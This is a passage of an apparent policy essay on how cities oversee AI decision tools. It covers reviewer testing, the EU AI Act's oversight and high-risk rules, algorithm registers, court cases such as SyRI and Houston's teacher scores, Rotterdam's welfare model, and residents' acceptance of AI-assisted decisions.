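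He proposes institutional oversight in two stages. In the first, the agency must justify the tool in writing. It has to show that the use would be acceptable if the tool were accurate enough, and then consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is. A trustworthy tool can do most of the work on decisions that need little judgement. If a decision needs a lot of judgement and the tool is unreliable, people should decide without it. In cases between these two, people should also decide without the tool unless tests show that it improves their decisions. The agency would run these tests before launch, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use the tool.

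In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and can reject the tool. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on surveillance technology. City departments must publish a report on the technology's proposed uses, effects and controls, which the council discusses at an open meeting. No department may use the technology until the council approves.

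His evidence shows that a city can't assume review works, but not that review never works, and he mentions the Allegheny study only briefly as an exception. His claim that oversight rules help bad tools into use also relies on examples, because nobody has counted the tools that agencies would have rejected if they couldn't promise a reviewer. A council can approve a long technical report as thoughtlessly as a clerk approves a score, but a council vote before launch puts responsibility on people whom voters can remove. Testing can also help officials stop a tool, as in Amsterdam, where the alderman stopped the city's model after a pilot compared it with caseworkers.

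Green's proposal also covers an objection from Amsterdam's Participation Council, which opposed scoring every welfare applicant, however accurate the scores were. A caseworker who corrects individual scores can't answer that objection, because caseworkers can't decide whether the city should score people.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for tools that it classes as high-risk, once those rules apply. Under Article 14, the company that provides such a tool must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

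- understand what the tool can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of the danger of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The provider builds some of these safeguards into the tool and identifies others for the user, such as a city, to put in place. Another article requires the user to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. When a tool identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, two people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

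These duties match much of what the experiments suggest reviewers need, especially authority and an understanding of the tool's limits. But Article 14 doesn't require a person to check every decision, and it sets no minimum share of mistakes that reviewers must catch. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak protection if the bias survives training. Green criticised the 2021 proposal for requiring that people be able to oversee the tool without requiring proof that they do it well, and this criticism still seems to apply to the final Article 14. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats oversight as a problem of organisation first and screen design second. A city could install every control the law requires and still give its reviewers too little time to use them.

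### How to tell whether review is real

The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change. A rate near zero may mean that the tool is excellent or that nobody is reading the files, so the rate means little alone. In the invented example, nearly half of the overrides are mistakes, even though the override rate of 3.9% sounds reasonable. A second person should re-examine a random sample of overrides and of accepted recommendations, without knowing which is which. The city should also compare override rates between groups of residents, in case reviewers give some people the benefit of the doubt more often than others.

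A city can directly measure how many mistakes reviewers catch by planting files with known errors in the normal queue and removing them before they affect anyone. If it plants 100 and reviewers catch 40, the true catch rate is probably between 30% and 50%. The city should also plant files with correct recommendations, because otherwise reviewers who reject everything would get a perfect score.

*Counting the Bandages* warns that planted errors can make reviewers look better at catching mistakes than they are. This may be because invented mistakes are often more obvious than real ones. The Los Angeles experiment is a better model because its wrong suggestions included some that language models had actually produced, and experts had verified the right answers. A city could build its test from its own tool's past mistakes. It should also keep planted cases rare, since reviewers who encounter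 an error in every fifth file will be more alert than usual.

The time spent on each case can show that reviewers aren't reading the files. If a file takes five minutes to read and the median review lasts 40 seconds, at least half the reviews are too short for the reviewer to have read the whole file. A long review is weaker evidence that the reviewer did read it, because someone may have left the file open while doing something else. Recording whether the reviewer opened the evidence behind the recommendation, such as the original application or the inspection photos, also helps.

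Mushkani (2025), in *Urban AI Governance Must Embed Legal Reasonableness for Democratic and Sustainable Cities*, suggests another measure: how often citizens successfully override a city's AI system. If many residents win appeals against decisions that a reviewer approved, reviewers are missing mistakes, but a low number may only mean that few people appeal.

The city needs to repeat these measurements, because reviewers' habits change. Judges in Kentucky at first adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back toward their previous habits, so a test in the first month is weak evidence of how reviewers will perform in the second year. Before launch, the council should also decide which results would lead to the tool's suspension, such as reviewers catching fewer than half of the planted mistakes two quarters in a row. If it waits until the results are bad,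 departments that depend on the tool will have a strong reason to ask for a delay.

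## How residents can see, challenge and reverse a decision

Successful appeals can reveal mistakes that reviewers missed, but only if residents get as far as appealing. Suppose a tool wrongly stops a tenant's rent payment. Whether she gets it back depends on five steps. The city has to disclose that it uses the tool, notify her that the tool was used in her case, give reasons she can check, let her appeal to someone who can change the decision, and remedy the mistake by paying the missing rent.

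Some people drop out at each link. In an invented case, a tool wrongly stops payments to 100 tenants. A letter reaches 80 of them, and half of the letters contain a reason specific enough to check. Half of the tenants who get such a reason appeal, and three-quarters of the appeals succeed:

100 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 15 payments restored

If every justified appeal succeeded, the total would rise only to 20. If every letter gave a reason tenants could check, it would rise to 30. If the city sends no letters, hardly anyone appeals. If the first successful appeal reveals a fault that affected all 100 tenants, staff can also correct the other 99 cases without waiting for complaints.

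### What the public lists reveal

A government can disclose its automated tools in a public list called an algorithm register. New York City Council's *Local Law 35* (2022) requires each city agency to report every year what its tools are for, what data they use, how staff use the results and which vendor is involved. The law doesn't require agencies to notify the people affected, give them reasons or hear their appeals.

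Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026) describes New York as one of a few cities that publish exactly which algorithms their agencies use. The latest list has 86 tools at 19 agencies, up from 31 tools at 11 agencies in 2022. According to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), another 39 agencies reported no tools, including those responsible for buildings, housing and sanitation.

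An agency that reports zero tools may have none, or its tools may fall outside the law's definition. Agencies report a tool only if it uses machine learning or similar methods, helps make policy decisions, and thereby materially affects the public. At a 2024 hearing, city officials stressed that algorithmic tools differ from AI applications (citymeetings.nyc, *Local Law 35 reporting on algorithmic tools*, 2024). The law also exempts spreadsheets, so a weighted ranking in a spreadsheet would probably go unreported even if it led the city to close a library.

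Some entries are detailed. New York's children's services agency has 100 housing vouchers for families who receive its prevention services. A model trained on about 140,000 past records estimates which families are most likely to apply for a place in a homeless shelter within a year, and the agency gets a ranked list every month. A service provider then meets the family and assesses its needs. The entry describes the list as one of several ways to find families, but it omits the model's error rate, how far down the list the agency goes and how a family could ask to be considered. The city labels the tool "informative", although ranking families for scarce vouchers seems closer to recommending.

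Amsterdam lists its tools in the Dutch national register, which also shows whether each tool is still in use and which impact assessments the city carried out. For at least four tools in use that the city classes as "impactful", the assessment field is blank. One compares faces to catch people who register under someone else's identity, and another recognises advertising signs for a tax. The city may not have done the assessments, or it may not have recorded them. It also classes a waste-detection tool as impactful, although the tool's entry describes its impact as low. Amsterdam does keep entries for tools it has dropped, such as Smart Check and a model for finding illegal holiday rentals, so a councillor can see what the city has already tried.

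San José, California, also publishes a register, and it asks vendors to fill in a standard fact sheet covering details such as training data and performance. This information is closer to what a council needs to judge a tool.

Journalists are the clearest example of people who use these lists. For *How NYC government is using AI* (2026), Route Fifty reviewed New York's list and found trivial uses, such as generating an app icon, alongside important ones that were barely described. For example, it couldn't tell where the city had placed security cameras that detect people entering restricted areas.

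Residents have had some influence on the form of New York's report. In the summer of 2025, officials held four sessions about it in Queens libraries, each with 10 to 30 people, and then added questions about how autonomous each tool is and how often agencies use it. At most 120 people attended, in a city of 8.5 million. Councillors have used the report unevenly. The law requires the city to send a report to the council's speaker every year, but in March 2024 Council Member Jennifer Gutiérrez had to ask the city's technology chief to share the 2023 report with her committee, as citymeetings.nyc's *Can the 2023 report on AI use across city government* (2024) records.

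There is no sign that residents use these lists to challenge decisions, probably because an entry describes a tool and not what it did in anyone's case. Even a long disclosure may not help. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the Canadian government's published assessment of a tool that sorts visa applications by risk with what applicants wrote on Reddit. The assessment is a questionnaire whose weighted score puts each tool in one of four impact levels, with stricter safeguards at higher levels. Applicants still tried to work out the criteria by comparing their results with those of strangers. People who post on Reddit may be more confused or disappointed than other applicants, but they wanted a reason for their own result, which a general assessment can't provide.

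### A secret model before a Dutch court

The Dutch government's fraud-detection system, System Risk Indication (SyRI), made it hard for people to challenge its results. It let municipalities and national agencies combine records on matters such as work, benefits, taxes, housing and debts. Software compared the records with a risk model, and officials examined the matches and reported people they considered worth investigating. The government kept the model and its indicators secret, and it didn't automatically tell people that they had been reported.

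People can't appeal against a report they don't know about, so several civil-rights groups, a trade union federation and two well-known writers sued the state over the legislation itself. The government argued that publishing the model would let fraudsters adapt their behaviour.

In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but they had too little information to check how the system worked. The two sides disagreed about whether it learned from data or followed a simple decision tree, and the court could not determine which was true. The court was also concerned that SyRI might discriminate, because the government had used it only in "problem districts".

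The government did not appeal. The court had not banned risk scoring and might have accepted a system with better safeguards. But the secrecy meant to protect the model from fraudsters also prevented the state from showing that the model was fair. A city that needs to keep some details private could at least let a court or an independent auditor examine them in confidence.

### A score that teachers could not check

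Teachers in Houston knew their scores but couldn't check them. The Houston Independent School District, which is separate from the city government, scored teachers using EVAAS, a statistical model from the software company SAS. The model estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, compared with what the pupils' earlier results would predict. The district could dismiss teachers for low scores.

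SAS treated the method as a trade secret. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores from the information he received, and the district did not verify them itself. Correcting a known mistake was also difficult because each teacher's score depended partly on the others'. The district would have had to recalculate every score, and correcting one teacher's score could change those of colleagues.

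The teachers' union sued under the US Constitution, which requires a fair procedure before the government takes away someone's property, including a public job that it may end only for good reason. In May 2017 a federal judge rejected most of the union's claims but let the fair procedure claim go to trial, because teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. He did not think SAS had to reveal its secrets, and suggested that the proper remedy was to stop a district from dismissing people based on secret scores.

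The two sides settled that October. The district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers who could not verify them, and paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs. A settlement doesn't bind other governments, and an applicant for a discretionary grant has a weaker claim than someone who already holds a job. Still, a city that buys a secret tool risks paying for scores it can't lawfully use against anyone.

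### What outsiders found in Rotterdam

Some faults are invisible to any one person, however well a decision is explained. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. It scored roughly 30,000 people a year on 315 characteristics, including age, gender, language skills and the length of their last relationship. It also used caseworkers' opinions, such as how well someone could persuade others.

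A mother under investigation could have checked whether the city had her age and address right, but she would have needed other people's scores to discover that the model tended to give mothers higher ones.

Rotterdam's own audit office could look further, and in 2021 it warned that the model might produce biased results, partly because of the data on language. The city stopped using the model that year. Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED then obtained the model itself and published their analysis in March 2023. When they ran it on different profiles, changing one characteristic at a time, scores rose for women, parents, young people and those who spoke little Dutch.

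Their investigation depended on Rotterdam releasing more than other cities agreed to, and on it accidentally including training data in the code behind some charts. A city shouldn't publish such data, because it contains the private details of people on benefits. It could instead give an independent auditor the right to test the model with the real data and publish the results for each group.

The audit office issued its warning about four years after the city began using the model. Stopping the model at that point protected people from future investigations but did not help those investigators had already visited. A complete remedy would have included finding the cases the model had selected and checking whether anyone had wrongly lost money.

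### When nobody receives a decision

An appeal works best when a city's decision concerns one person and depends on facts she knows. If the city refuses her a benefit on the grounds that her savings are too high, she can bring a bank statement, and the official can pay her without taking anything from anyone else. Good design can also reduce the number of appeals. Amsterdam's application form for the Bbz benefit contains a decision tree that can award it automatically, while applications that need more investigation go to an employee.

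Appeals are harder to resolve when people compete for a fixed number of places. If a family proves that New York's list for the 100 vouchers ranked it too low, the city must either find a 101st voucher or give the family one that would have gone to someone else. A city could reserve a few vouchers for successful appeals, but it would then offer fewer in the first round.

Residents of a low-ranked neighbourhood have an even harder time challenging a decision. Suppose a city ranks 200 streets for resurfacing and has money for 40. Residents of the street ranked 41st get no letter and may never hear of the ranking. No official has refused them anything, and usually no law entitles them to resurfacing this year. Even if one of them shows that the data on her street are wrong, she can't know whether the data on the other 199 are any better.

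New York already has a tool that affects areas in this way. Its children's services agency forecasts each borough's child-protection caseload for the next 12 months and uses the forecasts, along with staff turnover and team sizes, to decide where to send newly trained social workers. If the forecast for the Bronx is too low, social workers there may have less time for each family, but no family receives a decision about this. The forecast relies on past investigations, so it can miss need that nobody reported.

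Two Denver cases show how American law treats this difference. In 1908 the US Supreme Court held that the city had to hear property owners before charging them for paving their street. In 1915 it held that Colorado didn't have to hear every owner before raising the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40%. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that when a rule affects many people, they can't all have a direct voice, and they are protected by their power over those who make the rule.

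A street ranking resembles both cases, because the tool assesses each street on its own facts, as Denver did in 1908, but the results affect thousands of people, as in 1915. Holmes's answer works only if voters know that elected officials made the rule. If a vendor chose the weights and the council never saw them, residents have neither an individual hearing nor real power over whoever set the rule.

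### Remedies for a whole neighbourhood

The city can let residents object together before the money is spent. For the resurfacing programme, it could publish the draft ranking of all 200 streets with the data behind each score, then hold a hearing. Residents could correct facts, such as an inspection that is three years out of date, and argue about whether heavy traffic should count for more than a nearby school. Staff would run the ranking again with the corrections before the council votes. Fixing a mistake costs little at the draft stage. Once crews have resurfaced 40 streets, the city can at most guarantee a wrongly passed-over street a place in next year's programme.

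Some disagreements will remain even when the facts are correct. In *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) had residents of Montréal rate and rank images of streets. They agreed more about some easily visible features than about how inclusive a street was, and discussion narrowed their disagreements but did not end them. He also showed that a model trained on such ratings can score about 45,000 street images and map the whole city. A planning department could easily treat that map as a fact about which streets need help. Mushkani argues that averaging the ratings into one score would hide the disagreements, so the city should record them and let people deliberate over them.

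Residents of well-organised areas use hearings most, as they did with São Paulo's appeals over rejected proposals. Random street inspections, like those needed to find unreported potholes, would partly make up for this imbalance.

The council could also vote on each tool before staff use it, as Cambridge, Massachusetts, does with surveillance technology. Separate votes become impractical if the list is long and includes minor tools. New York's council would need more than 21 hours to consider the city's 86 tools at 15 minutes each. It would make more sense to vote individually on tools that affect people's rights or direct substantial sums of money, and to approve the rest as a group.

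A council vote is a stronger check if councillors have independent evidence. An auditor who reports to the council, rather than to the department that bought the tool, could test whether the ranking matches the condition of the streets and whether some districts systematically do worse. Relying on complaints to find such problems is risky, as New York's experience with its law on private employers' hiring tools shows. Hoodline (2026) reports that the city had received only two complaints about such tools in the period that state auditors reviewed, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the companies they examined.

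If the council approves the ranking tool for two budget years, its use ends after that unless supporters win a renewal vote. Without an expiry date, opponents would have to find the votes to stop a tool that the department has come to depend on. Mushkani proposes writing expiry and renewal terms into the vendor's contract, along with rights to audit the tool. The council should hold the renewal vote after the audit and several months before the expiry date, so that it has time to replace a bad tool instead of having to renew it or go without a list of streets.

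Finally, the council needs the power and the means to restore the earlier process. The engineers who used to choose the streets need a written record of their method and enough paid time to apply it again. The old method may have its own biases, as Amsterdam's caseworkers did, so restoring it can stop one known harm but doesn't guarantee fairness.

### Which city tools the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act gives residents some of these protections, but mainly when a tool affects them as individuals. Its strictest duties apply to a list of high-risk uses.

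| City use | On the high-risk list? |
| --- | --- |
| Deciding who gets, keeps or must repay essential public benefits | Yes |
| Ranking applicants for city jobs or school places | Yes |
| Prioritising emergency calls | Yes |
| Serving as a safety component in road traffic control or water supply | Yes, but without the impact assessment and right to explanation described below |
| Ranking budget programmes or streets for repair | No |
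| Answering residents' questions through a chatbot | No, but users must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI |

A tool for a listed use can fall outside the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. That exception doesn't apply to tools that profile individuals, so a model like Rotterdam's would very probably be high-risk. Rebates for home insulation are harder to classify, because it isn't obvious that they count as essential benefits.

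Before a public body first uses most kinds of high-risk tool, it must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights. The assessment must describe how and how often the body will use the tool, who could be harmed, how staff will oversee the tool, and what the body will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. The body must then notify the national regulator of the results.

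The Act also requires a city to tell people when it uses a high-risk tool to make, or help make, decisions about them. Someone who believes that a decision with legal or similarly serious effects has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear explanation of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act doesn't create a new right to have the decision reversed, so she still has to use the ordinary appeal under national law.

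These rules are not yet in effect. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that entered into force that July postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts. Until then, residents can rely on EU data protection law, which restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects. People can ask for a human to intervene in such a decision and can contest it.

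Neither law does much to help the street ranked 41st. The EU leaves national and local politics to decide how to rank budget items, which is defensible because councils should set their own priorities. But a council that wants an impact assessment or an explanation of its budget tool will have to require one itself.

### American state and city laws

The United States has no equivalent national law. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) concludes that legislators have introduced many bills but passed few laws, and that those laws are limited in reach. The constitutional right at issue in Houston applies nationwide, but it protects people only when they stand to lose something that the law recognises as theirs. Since January 2026, Texas has required government agencies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, but the requirement does not give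 them a way to appeal.

Such protections can disappear quickly, as they did in New York State. The state's LOADinG Act began in 2023 as a bill to make state agencies disclose automated decision-making tools, assess their impact and have people review some uses. The Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act* describes how legislators repeatedly repealed or narrowed those provisions, most recently in February 2026, while they extended protections for public employees to cities, towns and villages. An agency may not give an automated system duties that its employees currently perform, even if nobody loses a job.

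The Manhattan Institute opposes the law for preventing almost any productivity gain from AI, and a strict reading would rule out many of the savings cities hope for. The law may incidentally help residents, because a city whose staff still do the work can more easily switch a tool off. But the law gives a tenant who loses her rent payment no notice, reasons or appeal.

New York City has gone further, at least in law. In November 2025 its council voted 48 to 0 to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability. The office would assess the risks of tools before agencies use them, take questions and complaints from the public about specific tools, and carry out corrective action (intro.nyc, *NYC Council Introduction 199*, 2024). Two companion bills require it to set minimum standards for AI that affects the public and to publish a list of the systems it has assessed (New York City Council, 2025).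 All three bills are now law, as Local Laws 188, 193 and 195 (intro.nyc, *Local Laws of 2025*).

The package addresses a weakness the council itself had acknowledged, which was that agencies complied inconsistently with Local Law 35, Government Technology reported. It also gives residents somewhere to complain about a tool even if they have received no decision, which could help a low-ranked neighbourhood. How much the package helps will depend on whether the office has the staff to investigate and whether agencies follow its corrections. Almost a year after the vote, Council Member Gale Brewer was still asking how the office was working ahead of a council hearing on AI in October 2026, according to CBS News' *New York City Council AI hearing on Monday to feature testimony*.

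## What residents accept as legitimate

Residents' acceptance of a decision doesn't always match its legitimacy. They may reject an AI tool's recommendation even when the city has disclosed the tool, explained its results and heard appeals, and they may welcome a decision that the city had no right to make.

Public approval alone doesn't make a decision legitimate. Suppose a city's charter lets only the council award neighbourhood grants, but the mayor has an AI tool award them without asking the council. Most districts get more than before, and 80% of residents approve, but a court could cancel the awards because the mayor had no power to make them. The council then holds hearings, debates a formula and votes to move some of the money to two neglected districts. 60% of residents disapprove, but the council had the authority to decide, and voters can remove its members. Legal authority alone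 isn't enough either, since a council could lawfully approve a secret model that nobody can question.

AI can raise acceptance without changing how a city governs. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues, 2026) tested VoicesView, a tool that finds and summarises what residents have said at council meetings and links each statement to the original comment. Before using it, 28% of 72 residents of Ann Arbor and Seattle agreed that local government hears their voice. Afterwards 46% did, although neither council had changed anything in between. Some may have changed their answer because they learned that other people were already raising their concerns. But the people who speak at council meetings tend to be older and whiter than other residents and to own their homes, and a council can ignore them. The study was also small, and because it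 questioned the same people before and after, some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

### Politicians, AI or both

The closest evidence on budgeting comes from a German experiment about the European Union's annual budget. The experiment, run in April 2019, shares two researchers with *With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026). Its 572 participants saw the same chart of EU spending but read different accounts of who decides the budget: politicians alone, an AI system alone, or politicians who approve an AI system's suggestions. They then rated the decision on scales from 1 to 5. The table compares the other two groups' ratings with those of the group who read that politicians decide alone.

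| What people rated | AI suggests, politicians approve | AI decides alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Citizens' say in the decision | 0.26 lower | 0.49 lower |
| Fairness of the process | No clear difference | 0.35 lower |
| Chance of reaching the budget's goals | No clear difference | 0.22 lower |
| Approval of the decision | No clear difference | 0.35 lower |

Everyone saw the same spending, but people liked the budget less when a machine had decided it. Most of that difference disappeared when politicians kept the final decision, though people still felt that citizens had less say. Even under the existing process, in which politicians decide alone, people rated citizens' say at only 1.90 out of 5.

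The participants were volunteers from an online panel, and 59% had been through higher education, so they don't represent Germany as a whole. They also judged a hypothetical process for a distant budget. People might react more strongly if a tool recommended closing their own library.

Lünich and colleagues used a more representative sample of 1,205 Germans to study decisions about where to build wind farms, which are closer to the decisions cities make. In one version, an AI system proposed sites using data that included local acceptance, and in the other, a citizens' council proposed them. A public authority had to approve the sites in both. Participants rated citizens' say 0.23 points lower in the AI version, a small difference, and showed no detectable difference in their ratings of the fairness of the process, the expected results or their approval of the decision.

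Even the small difference may have little to do with AI. Most planning decisions don't involve a citizens' council, so the human version gave residents an unusually good chance to take part. The difference might be smaller if the comparison were with an ordinary planning office.

People also seem to judge a concrete proposal more favourably than the general idea. In a survey that Lünich and colleagues cite, only about 15% of Germans favour using AI in political decisions, yet the average fairness rating for the AI-supported process was slightly above the middle of the scale. A city that asks residents whether they want "AI in government" will learn little about how they would judge a particular tool.

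### Why people want a human involved

Lael Keiser, who has found the same preference in her own surveys, told KBIA that people tend to prefer systems in which humans dominate the decision or at least take part in it. Familiarity with AI has not removed this preference. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, 72% of American adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, but they are far less comfortable when AI makes decisions about them.

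A promise of human review may therefore lead residents to accept an AI system whether or not the review works. The caseworkers in Los Angeles often followed a chatbot's wrong suggestions, and a resident told only that "a person checks every case" can't know how often that happens. To deserve this trust, a city should publish how many mistakes its reviewers catch.

Some residents distrust human officials. Miller and Keiser (2021), in *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making*, start from the theory that people view a public service more favourably when its staff share their background. Automation removes those staff, but it also removes the officials whom residents distrust. *Humans or Machines* explains that red-light cameras raise both concerns, since some people worry about biased police officers and others object to a camera doing an officer's job.

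In *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence*, Gaozhao, Wright and Gainey asked people to compare services whose features varied. Respondents generally preferred officials from minority groups to AI, but those from minorities had no clear preference between AI and officials from outside their own group. Having a human in the loop may matter little to them unless they have some reason to trust that person.

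### The stakes and the kind of task

The evidence is mixed on whether people resist AI more as the stakes rise. Lünich and colleagues cite research in which people rated automated decisions as fairer than human ones in health and justice, and other research in which people turned to human advisers when risks were high. To test the effect of urgency, they had half of their participants read a quotation from Germany's economics minister describing energy as a weapon. Reading it made participants neither readier to accept AI nor more anxious to keep humans in charge. The researchers ran the survey in the summer of 2022, during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so many people may already have seen energy as a matter of security.

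Whether residents accept AI may depend on how political the decision is. In three UK studies, Haesevoets, Verschuere and Van Severen (2024) found that people preferred AI in a supporting role and accepted it more readily when the issue was less ideological. If so, residents should object less to AI timing traffic lights than to AI choosing between funding police and funding libraries.

### Trust in whoever is in office

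Residents' opinion of a tool depends partly on their opinion of the government using it. In the wind farm study, people who trusted politicians more rated both the AI-supported process and the citizens' council higher. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a distrusted city hall will struggle to win people over with a better tool.

Distrust of human government can also increase support for AI. The Washington Times (2025) reported a poll in which 41% of young American voters supported handing government decisions to AI. Robert Wyllie, a political scientist, read this as dissatisfaction with human government, since other surveys show that young people are fairly pessimistic about technology. In *Ad Machina*, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel reason that people will prefer politicians from their own party to AI but will find a switch to AI more attractive when the other party governs.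 If they are right, an election could reverse support for a budget tool even if the tool stayed the same, so a city could not count on that support lasting through a ten-year contract.

### Explanations can raise or lower acceptance

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a Belgian experiment by Kleizen and colleagues in which general information about AI ethics barely affected people's trust or their support for the policy. Their existing trust in government and worries about privacy mattered more.

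Specific information about how government uses AI has stronger effects on trust and on people's sense of control. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave 1,201 people in the UK short descriptions of AI in tax administration, welfare benefits or bail decisions. When the description stressed AI's efficiency, people trusted government more but felt that citizens had less control. Both trust and the sense of control fell sharply in all three areas when the description stressed that people couldn't understand the AI's decisions, that government could no longer do without the AI, or that nobody could easily challenge it.

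Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success," in which early gains encourage governments to use more AI and the public notices the loss of control only later. Their experiment measured reactions to a short text rather than opinions over several years, so it can't show that this will happen. But it does show why a city might be tempted to advertise the savings and not mention the vendor contract.

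*AI transparency is key for local governments, residents say* (PayIt, 2026) reports that nearly 90% of survey respondents said local governments should always disclose when they use AI in digital services. The survey is weak evidence because PayIt sells such services, but the result is unsurprising. A city that discloses a tool's weaknesses may well lose some support for it, which is how accountability should work if the weaknesses are serious.

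Explaining other residents' reasons may help more than explaining the technology. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay (2026) used an AI interviewer to ask people about their experiences of policy issues, then showed those experiences beside the predicted support for each policy. In a randomised experiment with 181 people, using the display increased trust and made decisions seem more legitimate, even though every participant saw some decisions go against their own preferences. A council could use a similar display to show parents why older residents want benches more than a playground. It could also use one to win acceptance for a badly chosen project, so residents should see the display before the vote, while they can still change the result.

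### Winners and losers

Whether people like the outcome often matters more than who decided it. In the wind farm study, people whose attitude to wind power was one point more favourable rated the decision 0.88 points higher and the process 0.48 points fairer. Switching from a citizens' council to AI made no detectable difference to either rating. Support also tends to weaken close to home. About 50% of Germans accept onshore wind farms in general, but only 35% accept one within 500 metres of their house.

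An average approval rating can hide the views of the people with most to lose. Welfare claimants are less willing than others to accept AI in the benefits system, even in exchange for faster decisions. Non-claimants overestimate claimants' willingness, even when researchers pay them for guessing correctly. A city might find that 70% of residents support a faster but slightly less accurate benefits tool, although most of those supporters will never use it. The city should survey claimants separately and report their answers next to the overall figure.

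### The argument from results

Surveys can't determine whether a council should delegate a decision. Supporters of delegation point out that unelected officials already make many decisions for residents. Engineers decide how much chlorine goes into the water, and health inspectors decide which restaurants must close. People rarely object, because they expect these experts to get better results than a council vote would. Supporters argue that an AI tool deserves the same authority if it gets even better results and treats people fairly.

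Cavaliere and Romeo, in *From poisons to antidotes*, propose a framework under which algorithmic decisions are compatible with democracy, and they argue that such decisions could help counter populist rhetoric. The second claim looks doubtful, because people with populist views tend to oppose AI in political decisions. Telling them that an algorithm made the decision could easily confirm their belief that nobody listens to them.

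The argument is strongest when almost everyone agrees on what a good result is. Nobody wants unsafe water, so a tool that detects contamination earlier is clearly better. The argument is much weaker for a choice between a library and a road, because somebody first has to decide what counts as better, as with the weights in a budget ranking.

A supporter could reply that the tool can learn what residents value from their own choices. Mushkani tried something close to this in Montréal. Working with 30 community organisations, he collected 37,710 comparisons between images of public spaces and used them to adjust an AI image generator. When residents compared its images with the original model's, they preferred the adjusted model in 700 judgements and the original in 300, and were neutral in 1,100. A vendor could truthfully advertise that the adjusted model won 70% of the judgements that expressed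 a preference, even though two-thirds of all judgements did not favour it. Mushkani would leave both the neutral answers and residents' disagreements about streets to public deliberation.

### The argument from authorisation

The opposing argument is that people who lose from a decision are entitled to ask why they should accept it. If the council funds the road, library users lose out for other people's benefit. In a democracy, part of the answer is that they had an equal vote for the people who decided and can try to replace them at the next election. That answer doesn't apply when a tool decides, even if it makes the same choice as the council would have, because nobody with a mandate has taken responsibility for setting library users' interests aside.

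This argument holds even if politicians are neither wise nor popular. It means that the low score for citizens' say in the EU budget study doesn't justify replacing politicians with software. If residents feel that nobody listens to them, removing the people they can vote out makes their position worse.

Elections can fail a small neighbourhood. It may lose every vote for twenty years, and its right to help remove the mayor gives it little protection if the rest of the city always outvotes it. A rule that guarantees each district a share of city money could protect it better. The council or the voters can adopt such a rule openly, and a court or auditor can check whether the city follows it, so protecting the neighbourhood doesn't require letting an AI system choose the city's priorities.

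### How far the comparison with expert agencies goes

Supporters of the argument from results can point out that voters don't directly remove experts either. The Bank of England is a good test because its interest rate decisions affect almost everyone in the country and its officials are unelected.

The Bank's independence has limits, though. Parliament gave the Bank its powers by law and could take them back by changing the law. The government sets the inflation target, and the Bank's governor must write to the finance minister when inflation misses it by more than one percentage point. The Bank also publishes the reasons for its decisions, and members of Parliament question its officials in public.

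A city council could set an AI tool's mandate by resolution. For example, it could require a street-repair tool to aim to reduce the number of roads in poor condition and to give every district a minimum share of repairs, and it could authorize the tool for two years. This mandate would be clearer than what most tools get from a contract or a pilot project, and auditors could check the tool's results against it.

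Software that ranks streets can report that one scored highly because of heavy traffic, but that doesn't justify counting traffic more than closeness to a school. It also can't account for information that nobody thought to include. If a resident says at a hearing that her street is the only route to a dialysis clinic, an engineer there can consider that the same evening, while the software can't until somebody adds it. The city therefore needs an official who takes responsibility for the ranking, defends it and can change it.

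Sanctions also work differently for officials and AI systems. Officials may want a bigger budget or a future job in the industry they regulate, and the threat of dismissal helps keep them honest. Wuttke and colleagues point out that an AI system has no such motives. That is an advantage, although the system's vendor does have its own interests. The system's results can still depart from the council's aims because of biased data or a badly specified goal, and the threat of dismissal can't correct either problem.

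A city may also find it harder to take back power it has given to an AI tool. Wuttke and colleagues draw on research showing that the more an agent's expertise exceeds that of whoever appointed it, the harder the agent is to monitor or overrule. This is already a problem with central bankers, and it is worse with an AI tool if the city has also laid off its own engineers.

Independent agencies make decisions that involve conflicts of interest as well as technical questions. When the Bank of England raises interest rates, savers gain and many people with mortgages lose. But even a very independent agency works towards an aim that elected politicians have set, and its officials must defend in public how they pursue it. A street-repair tool can come fairly close to that if it operates under a council resolution and a named engineer is responsible for it. This wouldn't be true of a tool that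 decided how much priority streets should get compared with libraries, because it would be setting its own aim.

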